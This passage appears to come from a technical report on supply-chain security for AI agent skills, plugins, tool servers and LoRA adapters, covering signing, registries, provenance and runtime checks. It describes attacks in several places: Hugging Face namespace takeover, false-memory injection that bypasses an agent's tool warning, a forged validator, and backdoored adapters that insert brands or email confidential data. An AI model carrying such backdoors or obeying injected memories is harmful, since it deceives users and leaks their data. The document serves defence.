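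*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends that every skill package carry its author's signature. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) lists a system like Sigstore for skills as future work. The necessary cryptography already exists, as NVIDIA's signed skills show, but signing isn't required and hosts don't check signatures.

### What a valid signature shows

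If a host has checked everything properly, a valid signature establishes that the files are identical to those listed in the signed manifest, and that whoever signed it controlled the expected key or login at the time. With a transparency log, the host can also tell roughly when the manifest was signed.

Verifying a component's signature doesn't show that the component is safe or its publisher honest. The signer may not have written it, since anyone can sign a copy of somebody else's files. Sharif, in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that a signature on a model's files covers neither the data used to train the model nor the answers the model gives.

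A signature also does not prove that anyone competent reviewed the component. NVIDIA says the purpose of signing is to confirm that "what shipped is what was reviewed". This is true if NVIDIA follows its procedure, in which staff scan and evaluate a skill before signing it, but the signature would still verify if someone had skipped the scan. The signature confirms only that the skill came from NVIDIA, so a user who relies on the review is trusting NVIDIA's staff and procedures.

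CoSAI also wants publishers to sign claims about their models, such as a score on a safety test. The signature would show whether anyone had altered the score later, but the publisher could still have run the test badly or made up the result.

CoSAI answers that signing makes someone accountable. If a publisher's claim turns out to be false, deployers can stop trusting that publisher, and investigators can trace which other models came from the same source. Once someone discovered the sabotage in the contract-review adapter, for example, every customer could compare hashes to see whether they had the bad version, and the software firm would know which release to investigate. Deployers could then stop trusting that version or, if necessary, everything the firm had signed.

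This is a good argument for signatures from established companies, which can't easily abandon their names. It is much weaker for anonymous publishers, whose signatures might never reveal who they are and who can open a new account when one is blocked.

CoSAI exaggerates when it says that signing and tracking models makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature can help a publisher show that a tampered copy was not its own release, but it is also evidence against the publisher if the release itself was harmful.

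## Checking names, registries and build records

People and programs usually request a component by name, but a valid signature doesn't show which component that name should fetch. If a deployer tells a host to install "pdf-processing", Anthropic, another honest developer and an attacker could each have signed a skill with that name, and all three signatures would verify. The host needs a separate record linking the name to a particular publisher, registry or hash.

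### Names that lead to the wrong component

The simplest attack relies on someone misreading or mistyping a name, as with the clawhubb skills on ClawHub. A registry can refuse new names that differ from an existing one by only a letter or two. An undated FAQ for the MCP Registry, the official catalogue of MCP tool servers, lists such a block as implemented or coming soon.

Such a block would not stop someone from taking a company's exact name on a platform where the company has no account. In a case recorded by Prompt Risk DB, a researcher registered an unverified organisation on Hugging Face under a company's name. Employees of the company found the organisation, assumed it was official and joined.

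Dependency confusion can cause a build system to install an attacker's package without any mistake by the user. Suppose Acme keeps an internal package, @acme/utils version 1.4, in a private registry, and an attacker learns the name from a leaked build log. If nobody has reserved the @acme prefix in the public registry, the attacker can publish a package there with the same name and number it 99.0. Acme's build system searches both registries and installs the attacker's package because it has the higher version number. McCann (2026) recounts in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* how the researcher Alex Birsan used this method in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations.

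Plugins can have the same problem because of the packages they install. The Agent Plugins specification lets a plugin start its tool server through a bare program name such as npx, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages. A signature on the plugin would then cover the package's name but not the code that npx fetches.

### Reused publisher names on Hugging Face

Models on Hugging Face have two-part names such as AIOrg/Translator_v1, in which the first part is the publisher's account name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the account name and upload a different model under the same full name.

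If the publisher deleted its account without transferring its models, downloads fail until an attacker registers the old name and recreates the model, and those failures may alert someone. If the publisher first transferred its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so downloads keep working. Once an attacker registers the old account name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and the same request fetches the attacker's version, but users see no interruption and have no reason to look at their code.

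Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models. On Google's Vertex AI, they found models that Google still listed as verified although the publishers' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names and uploaded a model with hidden code that would give them remote control of the machine running it. When they deployed the model, they got into its container, which had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The method also worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

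Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed. An attacker can still register a publisher's name before the next scan. The scans also don't protect the thousands of open-source projects in which the researchers found reusable model names written into the code.

A host could have rejected the replacement models by requiring the original publisher's key or by pinning the original model's hash. Pinning helps only deployers who downloaded the model before the takeover. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* describes MCPShield, a tool that keeps a file of pinned hashes for tool-server configurations.

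### A second signature from the registry

Most existing defences against dependency confusion are settings that control where the host looks for packages. GitHub, for example, lets administrators restrict plugin installation to approved marketplaces, although approved settings for particular teams can add others. McCann objects that such settings fail silently. If one is missing or wrong, the host installs the package from the wrong registry, and nothing in the package shows where it came from.

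McCann's solution is to give every registry its own key pair and have it sign each package it distributes. Publishing works like this:

1. The publisher lists the package's name, version and file hashes in a manifest and signs it.
2. The registry checks the signature against the key the publisher has registered, recomputes the hashes from the files and confirms that the publisher may use the name's prefix, such as @acme.
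3. The registry writes a statement containing its own identity, the hash of the publisher's manifest, the package's name and version, the time of acceptance and the checks it ran. It signs the statement and adds it to the package.

Before installing anything, the deployer records that only Acme's private registry may supply @acme packages. The deployer also saves the registry's fingerprint, which is a hash of its public key. The host then takes these steps:

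1. It asks only Acme's registry for the package.
2. It verifies the publisher's signature and the registry's signature.
3. It compares the fingerprint in the registry's statement with the saved one and checks that the statement covers the @acme prefix.
4. It unpacks the files and checks their hashes.

If a faulty setting sends the host to the public registry, the host may still download the attacker's version 99.0. The attacker's signature may be valid, and the public registry may have signed the package too. But the host rejects the package because the public registry's fingerprint doesn't match the saved one.

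McCann's analysis covers these attacks:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| A public package replaces a private one | Blocked, if the deployer has assigned the prefix to a registry |
| An outsider publishes under another organisation's prefix | Blocked, if the registry checks membership |
| Someone alters a package after publication | Detected |
| Someone alters the registry's database but lacks its signing key | Detected |
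| A publisher uses a lookalike name | Not addressed |
| Someone steals a publisher's or registry's key | Not addressed |
| Someone tricks an authorised publisher into releasing bad code | Not addressed |

The deployer has to trust that the private registry's server is secure, that nobody has stolen the signing keys and that the first fingerprint was genuine. The design also has no way to revoke a stolen key or warn people who have already installed packages signed with it.

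McCann also offers a proof that dependency confusion cannot succeed under these assumptions. It bounds the probability of an attack by

*P*(attack) ≤ *P*(configuration compromised) × *P*(registry key stolen)

and sets the second factor to zero. The proof has a gap. In the basic design, the saved fingerprint sits in the same configuration file as the rule about @acme. McCann's threat model includes attackers who can edit that file. Such an attacker could set up a registry, replace the saved fingerprint with its own and pass every check without stealing a key. McCann recommends keeping fingerprints in a separate, protected file, which would close the gap, so deployers should treat this precaution as essential.

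They would also need to turn on the right checks. McCann says in one place that the host verifies the registry's signature on every installation, but elsewhere lists that check only under the stricter verification modes. Typical verification took only one to two milliseconds in tests on a small package, so speed is no reason to leave the check out.

McCann built the system for Mashin, his company's platform for AI workflows. He compares it with eight established package systems and finds that none combines mandatory publisher signatures, registry keys, mandatory registry signatures and enforcement by the host. NuGet, Microsoft's package system, comes closest, but its registry signatures are optional and hosts don't check them by default. He lists Maven's signatures as optional and npm as having no registry signatures, but *AgentHub* (2025), a research agenda for sharing AI agents, reports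 that Maven Central requires signatures and that npm supports registry signatures. Even with those corrections, neither appears to have all four features.

### Build provenance with in-toto and SLSA

A registry's signature shows which registry distributed a package, but not how it was made. Build provenance supplies that information, usually in a format from in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps that produce a piece of software. An in-toto statement identifies one or more files by hash, gives the type of claim and then makes the claim (Kainan and Hershman, 2026, *Agentic process evidence*). SLSA uses this format for build records. These records cover the builder's identity, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of dependencies (Enyedi, 2026, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*).

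An invented record for a tool server that Acme publishes might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example | What the host compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Output | acme-calendar 2.1, hash 5f20c9d1 | The hash of the file it downloaded |
| Source | Acme's repository, at a particular commit | The repository the deployer expects |
| Builder | Acme's release workflow on GitHub | The builder the deployer expects |
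| Inputs | A networking library, hash b47e0a36 | A list of approved dependencies |

If someone replaces the finished file, its hash no longer matches the output hash in the build record. If someone builds acme-calendar from an altered copy of the repository, the record lists the wrong source. If the build used a different version of the networking library, the input hash changes. An attacker who steals Acme's signing key and builds the server on a laptop cannot produce a valid record from Acme's usual builder, as long as the builder signs with a separate key.

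in-toto can also cover the whole production process. The project's owner signs a list of the expected steps, such as building, testing and packaging, and of who may carry out each one. Each person or program signs a record of its own step. The host compares these records with the list, so it can detect that someone skipped the tests or that the wrong person packaged the release.

All of these checks depend on a trustworthy builder. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders added malicious code to updates of Orion, a network-management product. About 18,000 organisations downloaded the updates, which carried the company's genuine signature. Intruders who control a build system may be able to make it issue a record that lists the correct source but the hash of a malicious output. The TanStack attackers did something similar by corrupting a shared cache. A second, independent builder could expose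 the tampering by repeating the build and comparing hashes, but only if the same source and inputs always produce an identical file.

Build provenance also does not protect against malicious source code that the builder compiles correctly. The build record for Amazon's compromised release of its coding assistant could have been fully accurate, because the attacker's code was already in Amazon's own repository when the build began. The backdoor in xz, a compression tool used throughout Linux, came from a contributor who had gradually earned the right to change the project's code. A build record could have correctly named the project and commit without revealing the contributor's intentions. Enyedi cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on xz, directly or through other packages.

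Requiring a second reviewer for every change would make this kind of attack harder. The 2021 version of SLSA, as McCann summarises it, required two-party review at its highest level. But a reviewer can miss a well-hidden backdoor, such as the one in xz, part of which was inside test files.

Provenance is especially limited for skills because most have little to build. The release process may just copy a folder of text, so the record shows which repository and commit the text came from. That record will be correct even if the commit already contained a malicious sentence.

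AI agents now write much of the source code, which creates another gap. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, point out that a malicious tool or injected instruction can influence an agent's code without leaving a trace in the commit. They propose a signed record that links each commit to the agent sessions that produced it, including the models and tools involved. They describe the design but report no results from using it.

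### What Agent Plugins and the MCP Registry require

The Agent Plugins specification leaves nearly all of these checks to the host. A plugin's name must have 1 to 64 characters and can contain only lowercase letters, digits, hyphens and periods. It doesn't have to include the publisher's name, and publishers don't have to prove they have a right to the name they choose. For example, the specification gives acme.tools as a valid name, and a publisher who doesn't work for Acme could choose it.

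The plugin format deliberately leaves publisher identity, provenance, signatures and distribution to the developers of each agent, explains Kirschner (2026), a core maintainer of the project, in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*. This narrow scope probably made it easier for competing companies to agree on the format, but it also means that two agents can fetch different plugins for the same name.

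The format for individual skills has the same limitation. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists the six fields allowed in a skill's header: name, description, licence, compatibility, allowed tools and metadata. None is for a publisher's verified identity or signature.

The MCP Registry, which is still in preview, has much stricter naming rules. A publisher who logs in through GitHub gets names that begin with io.github and the account name, such as io.github.alice/weather-server. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under the organisation's name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could have overwritten the organisation's servers.

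A company can use its web domain instead. It places a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, then proves at login that it holds the private key. This shows that the company controls the domain, but it doesn't verify the server's code, because the signature covers only the login.

The code for a server listed in the MCP Registry is usually in another registry, such as npm. The MCP Registry requires an npm package to contain the server name given in its entry, which prevents someone from claiming another publisher's package. The software company StackOne lists similar proofs for other package types, but only the one for the MCPB format involves a hash of the file. The MCP Registry leaves malware scanning to the package registries and to marketplaces that reuse its listings.

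A verified name is only as secure as the account or domain behind it. Someone who buys a company's expired domain can put a new key in its DNS records. The buyer could then publish under the company's verified name unless the registry notices the change of ownership.

### How often plugins conform and names collide

Sahu found that 6.2% of the plugin bundles in his collection conformed to the Agent Plugins standard about two months after its publication. The share was 10.4% in repositories that had changed during the last 30 days of the study. Adding the line that identifies the version of the standard would let 96.6% of the bundles load. But about 40% would load with at least one field ignored, because hosts must ignore fields that aren't in the standard. Many of these fields list what the plugin contains, which a deployer might want to check before installing it.

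Some plugins don't have a consistent name. Sahu found 9,857 bundles with more than one description file and examined a random sample of 3,998. In 7.3% of the sample, the files gave different names for the plugin. If a deployer approves plugins by name, the same bundle could pass in one agent and fail in another.

Name collisions are far more common. Sahu looked at 31,901 bundles that contained named skills, commands, hooks or sub-agents (helper agents that a main agent can call). Of these bundles, 81% shared at least one such name with another plugin, and 74% shared one with a plugin from a different owner. The most common name, code-reviewer, appeared in plugins from 300 owners, and systematic-debugging appeared in plugins from 221.

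These figures don't measure how often users run into a clash, because each user installs only a tiny fraction of the plugins. Most shared names are probably accidental, since code-reviewer is an obvious name for something that reviews code. But a malicious publisher could add a skill called code-reviewer to an otherwise useful plugin and hope that the host runs it instead of the one the user trusts. If the deployer has approved both publishers, both signatures will pass verification.

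When two skills have the same name, the outcome depends on the host. Anthropic adds the plugin's name to each of its skills to keep them apart. GitLab's agent used the first match it found, according to its documentation. Agent Plugins has no rule, and its working group rejected a proposal for one because it "would be too much of an imposition" on agent developers. Sahu objects that the group judged the burden of a rule without measuring the harm from not having one.

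Sahu recommends that every agent identify skills by plugin and skill name together, as Anthropic does. This would distinguish two code-reviewer skills from plugins with different names. But an attacker could still copy the plugin's name too, because Agent Plugins lets anyone use any name. To prevent that, the full name would also have to include a verified publisher name, as in the MCP Registry.

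## Enforcing the check when a component loads and runs

A host may run a skill for months after verifying it at download, and that check can't detect later changes. Somebody can edit the files on the host's disk, the agent can gain new tools, and a remote server can change its behavior without changing its description.

Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it in agents that read a file or a web service's reply and act on it later. They wrote 66 realistic tasks and tried three defences together: rewriting prompts, watching for changes, and merging the check and the action into one tool. The share of runs with such a flaw fell only from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, found just one other paper on the problem. That paper studied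 ten open-source browser agents and showed that web pages can change between an agent's plan and its action.

An installed component is easier to check than a web page because the host already has a hash to compare it with. The host only has to repeat the comparison at the right moment.

### Files that change after installation

The pdf-processing skill loads in stages, so its Python script may run long after the host checked the folder. If malware on the computer edits the script in between, a host that hashed it only at installation will run the altered version. An attacker can also swap model weights between the check and their use.

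*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGIL, a system that repeats the check every time a skill loads. Reviewers first approve the skill, and a tamper-evident registry stores its hash and its list of permissions. Every skill must then pass through a loader that fetches the registry's record, hashes the skill it is about to load, compares that hash with the recorded one and applies the permissions, all before the model receives any of the skill.

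In tests with 1,079 real skills, SIGIL scored 100% against tampering with local copies and 95.1% against publishers who changed a skill after approval. The local part of the check took less than half a millisecond, and contacting the registry took 52 to 158 milliseconds, depending on the kind of database or blockchain behind it.

SIGIL's threat model assumes that the attacker can't replace the loader, which the AI provider runs. But on a user's own computer, malware that can edit a skill can often also edit the program that checks it. The host should run exactly the bytes it hashed, for example from a read-only copy. Otherwise an attacker could change them in the short gap between the hash and the run.

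### Capability-bound certificates

Hashing each skill doesn't reveal when an agent gains a new one. Suppose a company gives a coding agent the password to its private code because the agent can only write code and run tests. The agent later installs a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The password still works, so the agent can now read the private code and send it anywhere.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calls this silent capability escalation and proposes a certificate that ties an agent's identity to everything it can do. The certificate names the agent, its public key and its model, and it includes a hash of the agent's complete list of tools. Each tool *i* contributes its identity *sidᵢ*, its version *verᵢ*, a hash of its code *hᵢ* and its permissions *Pᵢ*. The issuer puts the entries into a standard form and computes

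*H*_cert = SHA-256({(*sid₁*, *ver₁*, *h₁*, *P₁*), …, (*sidₙ*, *verₙ*, *hₙ*, *Pₙ*)})

When the agent asks for access at time *t*, the verifier recomputes the hash over the agent's current tools, giving *H*(*t*), and allows access only if *H*(*t*) = *H*_cert. The hash doesn't cover the agent's conversations and memories, so ordinary use doesn't invalidate the certificate. Adding a tool, widening a permission or replacing a tool's code under the same name and version changes the hash and invalidates the certificate.

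The verifier works through four phases and refuses access if any of them fails:

1. **Certificate chain.** The chain must start from an authority the verifier trusts, every signature must be valid, and no agent may pass on more authority than it has.
2. **Tools.** The current hash must equal the certified one.
3. **Limits.** Each password or key has a risk tier, and the agent's certificate must allow that tier.
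4. **Revocation.** The issuer must not have withdrawn the certificate.

For the coding agent, the tools might look like this (the values are invented):

| Tool | Version | Code hash | Permissions | In the certificate | Installed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generator | 1.3 | 8a41c0f7 | Write in the project folder | Yes | Yes |
| Test runner | 2.0 | 3be962d1 | Run tests in the project folder | Yes | Yes |
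| Web browser | 4.1 | c7705e2a | Open any website | No | Yes |

The certified hash, 61d9f3b8, covers only the first two tools. Adding the browser changes the current hash to e04a7c15. The first phase passes because the certificates haven't changed, but the second fails, so the verifier withholds the password to the private code. Under Zhou's rules, the agent stays locked out until a person or organisation with the right authority approves the new set of tools.

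The published procedure doesn't quite enforce that, because it checks only the agent's current tools. An agent could install the browser, use it, remove it and then pass the next check. The verifier would have to revoke the certificate at the first mismatch to keep the agent out.

In Zhou's tests, checking the certificate chain took 97 microseconds and comparing the two hashes took less than one. The full overhead for a tool call was about 0.62 milliseconds, mostly for writing a log entry. A typical call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. These figures probably leave out re-reading each tool's code, because Zhou's program hashed a list of ten tools in about five microseconds, which is too short a time to read more than a few pages of source code. A host that reuses the code hashes from installation would save time but miss later edits to a script.

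The verifier also needs an accurate list of the agent's tools. In a version of the design that hides the list from outsiders, the agent computes its own current hash, so a compromised agent might submit its old list. A proxy would detect a call to an unlisted tool, but only if the call goes through the proxy.

Frequent updates are another difficulty. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 new certificates a year. Issuing them takes very little computing, but somebody has to approve them. Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically and entries that accept a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. Both would save work by removing the human approval that the design depends on, so a malicious version 2.1 would pass the check.

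The verifier can't hash the code of a closed-source tool, so Zhou's manifest uses a hash of the tool's public description (its name, version and interface) instead. If the provider changes the program but not the description, the hash stays the same and the agent keeps its access.

### Servers that change behind the same description

Any remote tool server can change in this way. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways a provider can attack its users after gaining their trust. The provider can rewrite a tool's description after a review, redirect the tool to another address, add a backdoor without changing the interface, or alter the tool's behaviour in steps too small to raise an alarm.

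Clients often miss even a changed tool description. According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, standard clients approve a tool once, often by its name, and usually don't fetch and check its definition again before each call. A client could catch these changes by hashing the description before every call, but that wouldn't detect a change in the program behind the description.

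Registry records can't show whether a tool's definition changed between versions of a server, because the registry keeps no versions of those definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of successive versions from 8,900 MCP servers, but it could compare only the servers' descriptions, package names and addresses.

The alternative is to test what a tool does. In *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the host sends a tool a set of test inputs at approval and saves the answers, leaving out details such as timestamps. Later the host sends a secret random selection of the same inputs and refuses the tool if the new answers differ too much from the saved ones.

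In repeated tests of 59 tools from 16 real MCP servers over eleven weeks, 7 tools changed their answers even though their versions were pinned. The changes need not have been malicious. In a separate trial, a tool whose behavior had changed while its description stayed the same corrupted 15 of an agent's 16 tasks. With the test in place, the number fell to 9. The agent's success rate was the same either way, so a deployer who tracked only task completion would have noticed nothing.

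Small changes take many more probes to detect. Suppose *N* tools share a description and the host wants to pick out the genuine one with a chance of error no greater than *δ*. Chen and colleagues prove that *m* random probes are enough if

*m* > (2/*γ*²) ln(2*N*/*δ*)

where *γ* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much further the wrong tools' answers are from the saved ones on average. With ten tools and a 5% chance of error, the host needs 48 probes if *γ* is 0.5 and 1,199 if it is 0.1. A server that misbehaves only on rare inputs is therefore expensive to catch. In the experiments, two altered tools always passed because no saved input triggered the change. A server that gives correct answers while copying the conversation to an attacker would pass as well.

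### Verification levels for skills

Every check so far compares a component with an approved version, which may itself have been bad. The skill format that Metere proposes in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* therefore records how much anyone has done to verify the skill's behaviour, separately from who signed it. The manifest lists the skill's capabilities, such as reading files in a certain folder, contacting a certain server, starting a program or making a payment. It also gives one of four verification levels, which determine when the host must stop and ask a person:

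| Level | Evidence about the skill's behaviour | Actions that need no human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Those the host can undo |
| Declared | An authorised signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of capabilities | Also irreversible actions on the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with hostile agents | The same, but the host compares its log with the results and stops the session if they disagree |
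| Formal | A program can check a proof that the skill stays within its list | The same as for a tested skill |

An action counts as reversible if the host can restore the previous state by itself. The host can hold a file edit in memory and discard it, but it can't take back a sent email.

The host verifies every skill at startup, before it reads anything from outside. It checks the signature, confirms that the signer has the authority to claim the stated level, and passes the list of capabilities to a gate, a program between the agent and the outside world. The set of skills then stays fixed for the session. If the agent tries to edit a skill, a person has to approve the change, and the host must verify the new version before the next session. This removes most of the opportunity to alter a skill between its check and its use, provided that only the agent can change the files.

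The host also checks clearances, which limit the sensitivity of the skills that a given signer may sign and a given user may load. Metere writes that most agent software trusts a skill if it has a valid signature and sufficient clearance. But both checks concern people's authority, not the skill's behaviour. Under Metere's rules, a skill that has passed only these checks remains unverified, and the agent has to ask before every irreversible action.

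The declared level is a weak point in this scheme because it rests on the signer's reputation. A thief with an authorised signer's key could mark a malicious skill as declared, avoid most of the approvals, and write the skill's list of capabilities. Metere limits the clearance and verification level that each signer may claim, but not the capabilities a signer may request. A deployer could add that limit, for example by refusing network access to every skill from a publisher of form-filling tools, even if the manifest lists it.

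Metere also gives two rules for capabilities that a skill failed to declare. Under one, the gate blocks them outright, and under the other, it may refer irreversible ones to a person. Blocking them is safer, since the list is meant to spare people from judging each action under pressure.

To reach the tested level, a skill has to run alongside agents whose prompts push them to delete and alter files. The host then compares the actual changes with its log of approved actions, and the two must match exactly. In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison detected every fault that Metere planted and raised no false alarms, but all the faults were of four kinds that it detects by design. Metere acknowledges that the comparison misses harmful text written to an approved file, and data that an agent reads and leaks through a hidden channel, so a tested skill could still do either.

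When Metere defined the formal level, nobody had shown how to reach it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes treating a skill's scripts and its prose separately. Software can analyse a script without running it and work out an upper limit on what it could do. No such analysis exists for a model that reads the prose, so the host has to check each tool call the model makes. The proof comes with the skill, and the host checks it again at startup, so the deployer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it.

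The gate also has to be a program that the model can't overrule. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, tested a softer approach, a warning in the model's context that told the agent to inspect a tool's code before using it and to refuse if it couldn't. Agents failed to refuse a malicious tool in 90.6% of runs without the warning and 9.4% with it. But when Han planted a false memory that the user had already approved the tool, the failure rate with the warning rose to 61.7%. Adding a note that old memories were unverified lowered it to 4.4%. Han concludes that such warnings are useful signals but no substitute for permissions and sandboxes.

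### When the attacker has the signing key

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) measured how much signatures help once an attacker can produce valid ones. They tested approvals sent between agents, not publishers' signatures on components, but a stolen key causes the same problem in both cases.

They built a system with four parts. A supervisor, which is an ordinary program, passes each task along. A researcher gathers information, a validator decides whether to approve the action, and an executor carries it out on a sandboxed database with the headers of 1,000 real emails. Before acting, the executor makes two checks:

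- The approval must carry a signed token that is valid for this task only and that nobody has used before.
- A separate policy program must allow the action. It makes its own decision and ignores the validator's opinion.

In the attack, a malicious routine replaces the validator. It approves everything and uses the stolen signing secret to produce a valid token each time. Safin and colleagues ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, with each combination of the two checks:

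| Token check | Policy check | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 100% |
| On | Off | 100% |
| Off | On | 0% |
| On | On | 0% |

The policy check alone stopped everything that the policy and token checks stopped together, even though the attacker controlled the validator throughout.

The first half of this result follows from the set-up, because a check for valid tokens can't stop someone who can make them. The second half needs more care because the main policy copied the labels that the researchers used to score the tasks, so it was bound to get every unsafe task right. To address this, they wrote a second policy without the labels, using only the proposed action, the resources it would touch and a list of what is allowed. With both checks on, this policy also stopped every unsafe task, and it allowed every safe one in the runs with the malicious validator. But the same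 team wrote the policy and the tasks, and a real deployer would find it much harder to write a list that fits so well.

The comparison of the four combinations was also small, with one model and one run of the 60 tasks, although the full system gave the same result against this attack in three runs. Safin and colleagues write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission", but they don't conclude that tokens are useless. A token can prevent forgery and stop the reuse of an old approval when the attacker doesn't have the secret, though they did not test this.

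The policy check worked because the attacker couldn't use the stolen secret to change the policy. A host that takes a skill's permissions straight from its signed manifest lacks that protection, since whoever steals the publisher's key can sign a manifest with any permissions. The deployer therefore needs to set the upper limit on permissions and keep it where no publisher's key can be used to change it.

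### Least privilege and isolation

Least privilege means giving a component only the access that its task requires. A deployer can set limits on access based on a component's origin without letting the publisher choose them. For example, a company might let its own skills reach internal servers, let a known vendor's skills reach only that vendor's server, and confine all others to a sandbox. A valid signature then determines which limits apply, and an attacker who steals a signing key gets no more access than the real publisher had.

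Suppose someone steals the signing key for the pdf-processing skill and signs a version that sends every completed form to an outside server. That version passes all the host's signature and hash checks. If the deployer lets the skill read and write in only one folder and blocks its network access, the forms stay on the computer. The attacker can still corrupt the forms in that folder, but can't reach the user's passwords or other files.

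Some permissions are too broad to limit much. Zhou points out that a certificate can record that an agent may run code or use a command line, but not what code it will run. A skill with that permission can do anything the surrounding system allows, so the host has to isolate it, for example by running its scripts in a container with its own files, no saved passwords and a short list of servers it can contact. Zhou's other option is to monitor everything the code does, which Zhou estimates could take at least as much computing as the agent itself.

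The isolation has to hold while the component is running. Qu and colleagues use the term "tool integrity" for the goal of confining every skill, plugin and script to its declared interface and documented behaviour, so that an image generator can't also read the user's login keys. The general-purpose agent defences they reviewed mostly leave this out because they are designed on the assumption that tools do what they claim. Those defences control which tool the agent calls and with what inputs, but not what the tool then does. Qu and colleagues also cite a Snyk demonstration in which an agent ran without its configured sandbox limits in force. A deployer should therefore try a forbidden action from inside the sandbox before relying on it.

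Neither least privilege nor isolation prevents a component from misusing access that it needs. A skill that sends invoices must be able to send email, so a malicious version can send false invoices to the right customers. The sabotaged contract-review adapter can do damage without any file or network access of its own, because the lawyers read its answers and act on them.

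## Binding a fine-tuned adapter to its base model

A deployer has to judge an adapter by its answers, which the adapter and its base model produce together. The same signed adapter can behave well on the base model used in testing and badly on the one a company runs.

### How an adapter changes a model

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. A LoRA adapter leaves a base matrix *W* alone and adds a correction built from two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*:

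*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) × *B* × *A*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The publisher chooses the rank *r*, which is usually small, and *α*, which sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, *B* and *A* hold 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter stores 131,072 numbers for this matrix, less than 0.8% of the original. If *α* is 32, the host doubles the product of *B* and *A* before adding it to *W*.

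A typical adapter for Meta's Llama-2-7B is about 10 MB, compared with 14 GB for the model (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*). A deployer can therefore keep one base in memory and switch between many adapters.

Training adjusts *B* and *A* until their product, added to one particular *W*, gives good answers. An adapter is a bit like a list of corrections to one edition of a book. A correction such as "delete the second word on line 9" may make no sense in the next edition.

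The adapter also depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into numbered pieces before the model processes it. The adapter was trained on only one tokenizer's output. If another tokenizer splits "indemnity" differently or numbers the pieces differently, the model receives a different input for the same contract.

The scale is usually stored in a settings file beside the weights. Changing *α* from 32 to 16 in that file halves the correction but leaves *B* and *A* unchanged, so a signature on the weights alone would still verify.

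### Adapters with hidden behaviour

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. In their 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues put backdoors into two adapters for Llama-2-7B, one for mathematics and one for coding. The backdoors were meant to make the model include the name "Amazon" in its answer when a question concerned OpenAI. The model did so 92.5% of the time with the mathematics adapter and 85% with the coding adapter, but never with the clean versions.

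The backdoored mathematics adapter scored 0.299 on a standard test, compared with 0.302 for the clean version and 0.277 for the base model alone. A user who tested only its mathematics would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

The team then attached both adapters to Llama-2-chat, a related model with extra safety training:

| Adapter | Skill score of Llama-2-chat alone | Skill score with the backdoored adapter | "Amazon" rate on the original base | "Amazon" rate on Llama-2-chat |
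|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.284 | 0.304 | 92.5% | 60% |
| Coding | 0.138 | 0.106 | 85% | 15% |

The coding adapter made its new base worse at coding and still inserted the brand in 15% of answers. An adapter can therefore be harmful on the wrong base even when its useful skill no longer works there.

The group's later paper, *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), showed that an attacker could spread a backdoor by training one backdoored adapter and merging it into adapters for various tasks, with no further training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the backdoor worked about 96% of the time in adapters for commonsense reasoning. Those adapters scored 84.8 on average, compared with 87.5 for clean ones and 70.4 for the base model. Merging reduced coding scores more, from 43.7 to 34.9. Results varied with the base model.

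An attacker could do this to popular adapters and publish the results as improved versions. A host that requires the original publisher's signature would reject the merged file, but someone browsing for a good adapter isn't looking for a particular publisher's signature.

In September 2026 Red Hat reproduced an attack that used an adapter to leak data through an agent's email tool. The 35 MB adapter, made for a small Qwen model, took about six minutes to train on one consumer graphics card. When a prompt contained confidential drug data, the model emailed the data to an outside address and then gave the user a normal reply. It handled an ordinary email and a public question correctly, which shows why testing an adapter on everyday requests isn't enough. The demonstration used only four prompts and a fake email tool, so it is weak evidence of how reliably the attack works.

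Adapters for image models can carry backdoors too, and *When LoRA Betrays* reports a success rate of 99.8% for one method. All these rates are specific to the models on which researchers measured them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reran a range of fine-tuning attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model. Some attacks that worked on older models no longer worked on newer ones. An audit of an adapter on one base model is therefore weak evidence about its behavior on another.

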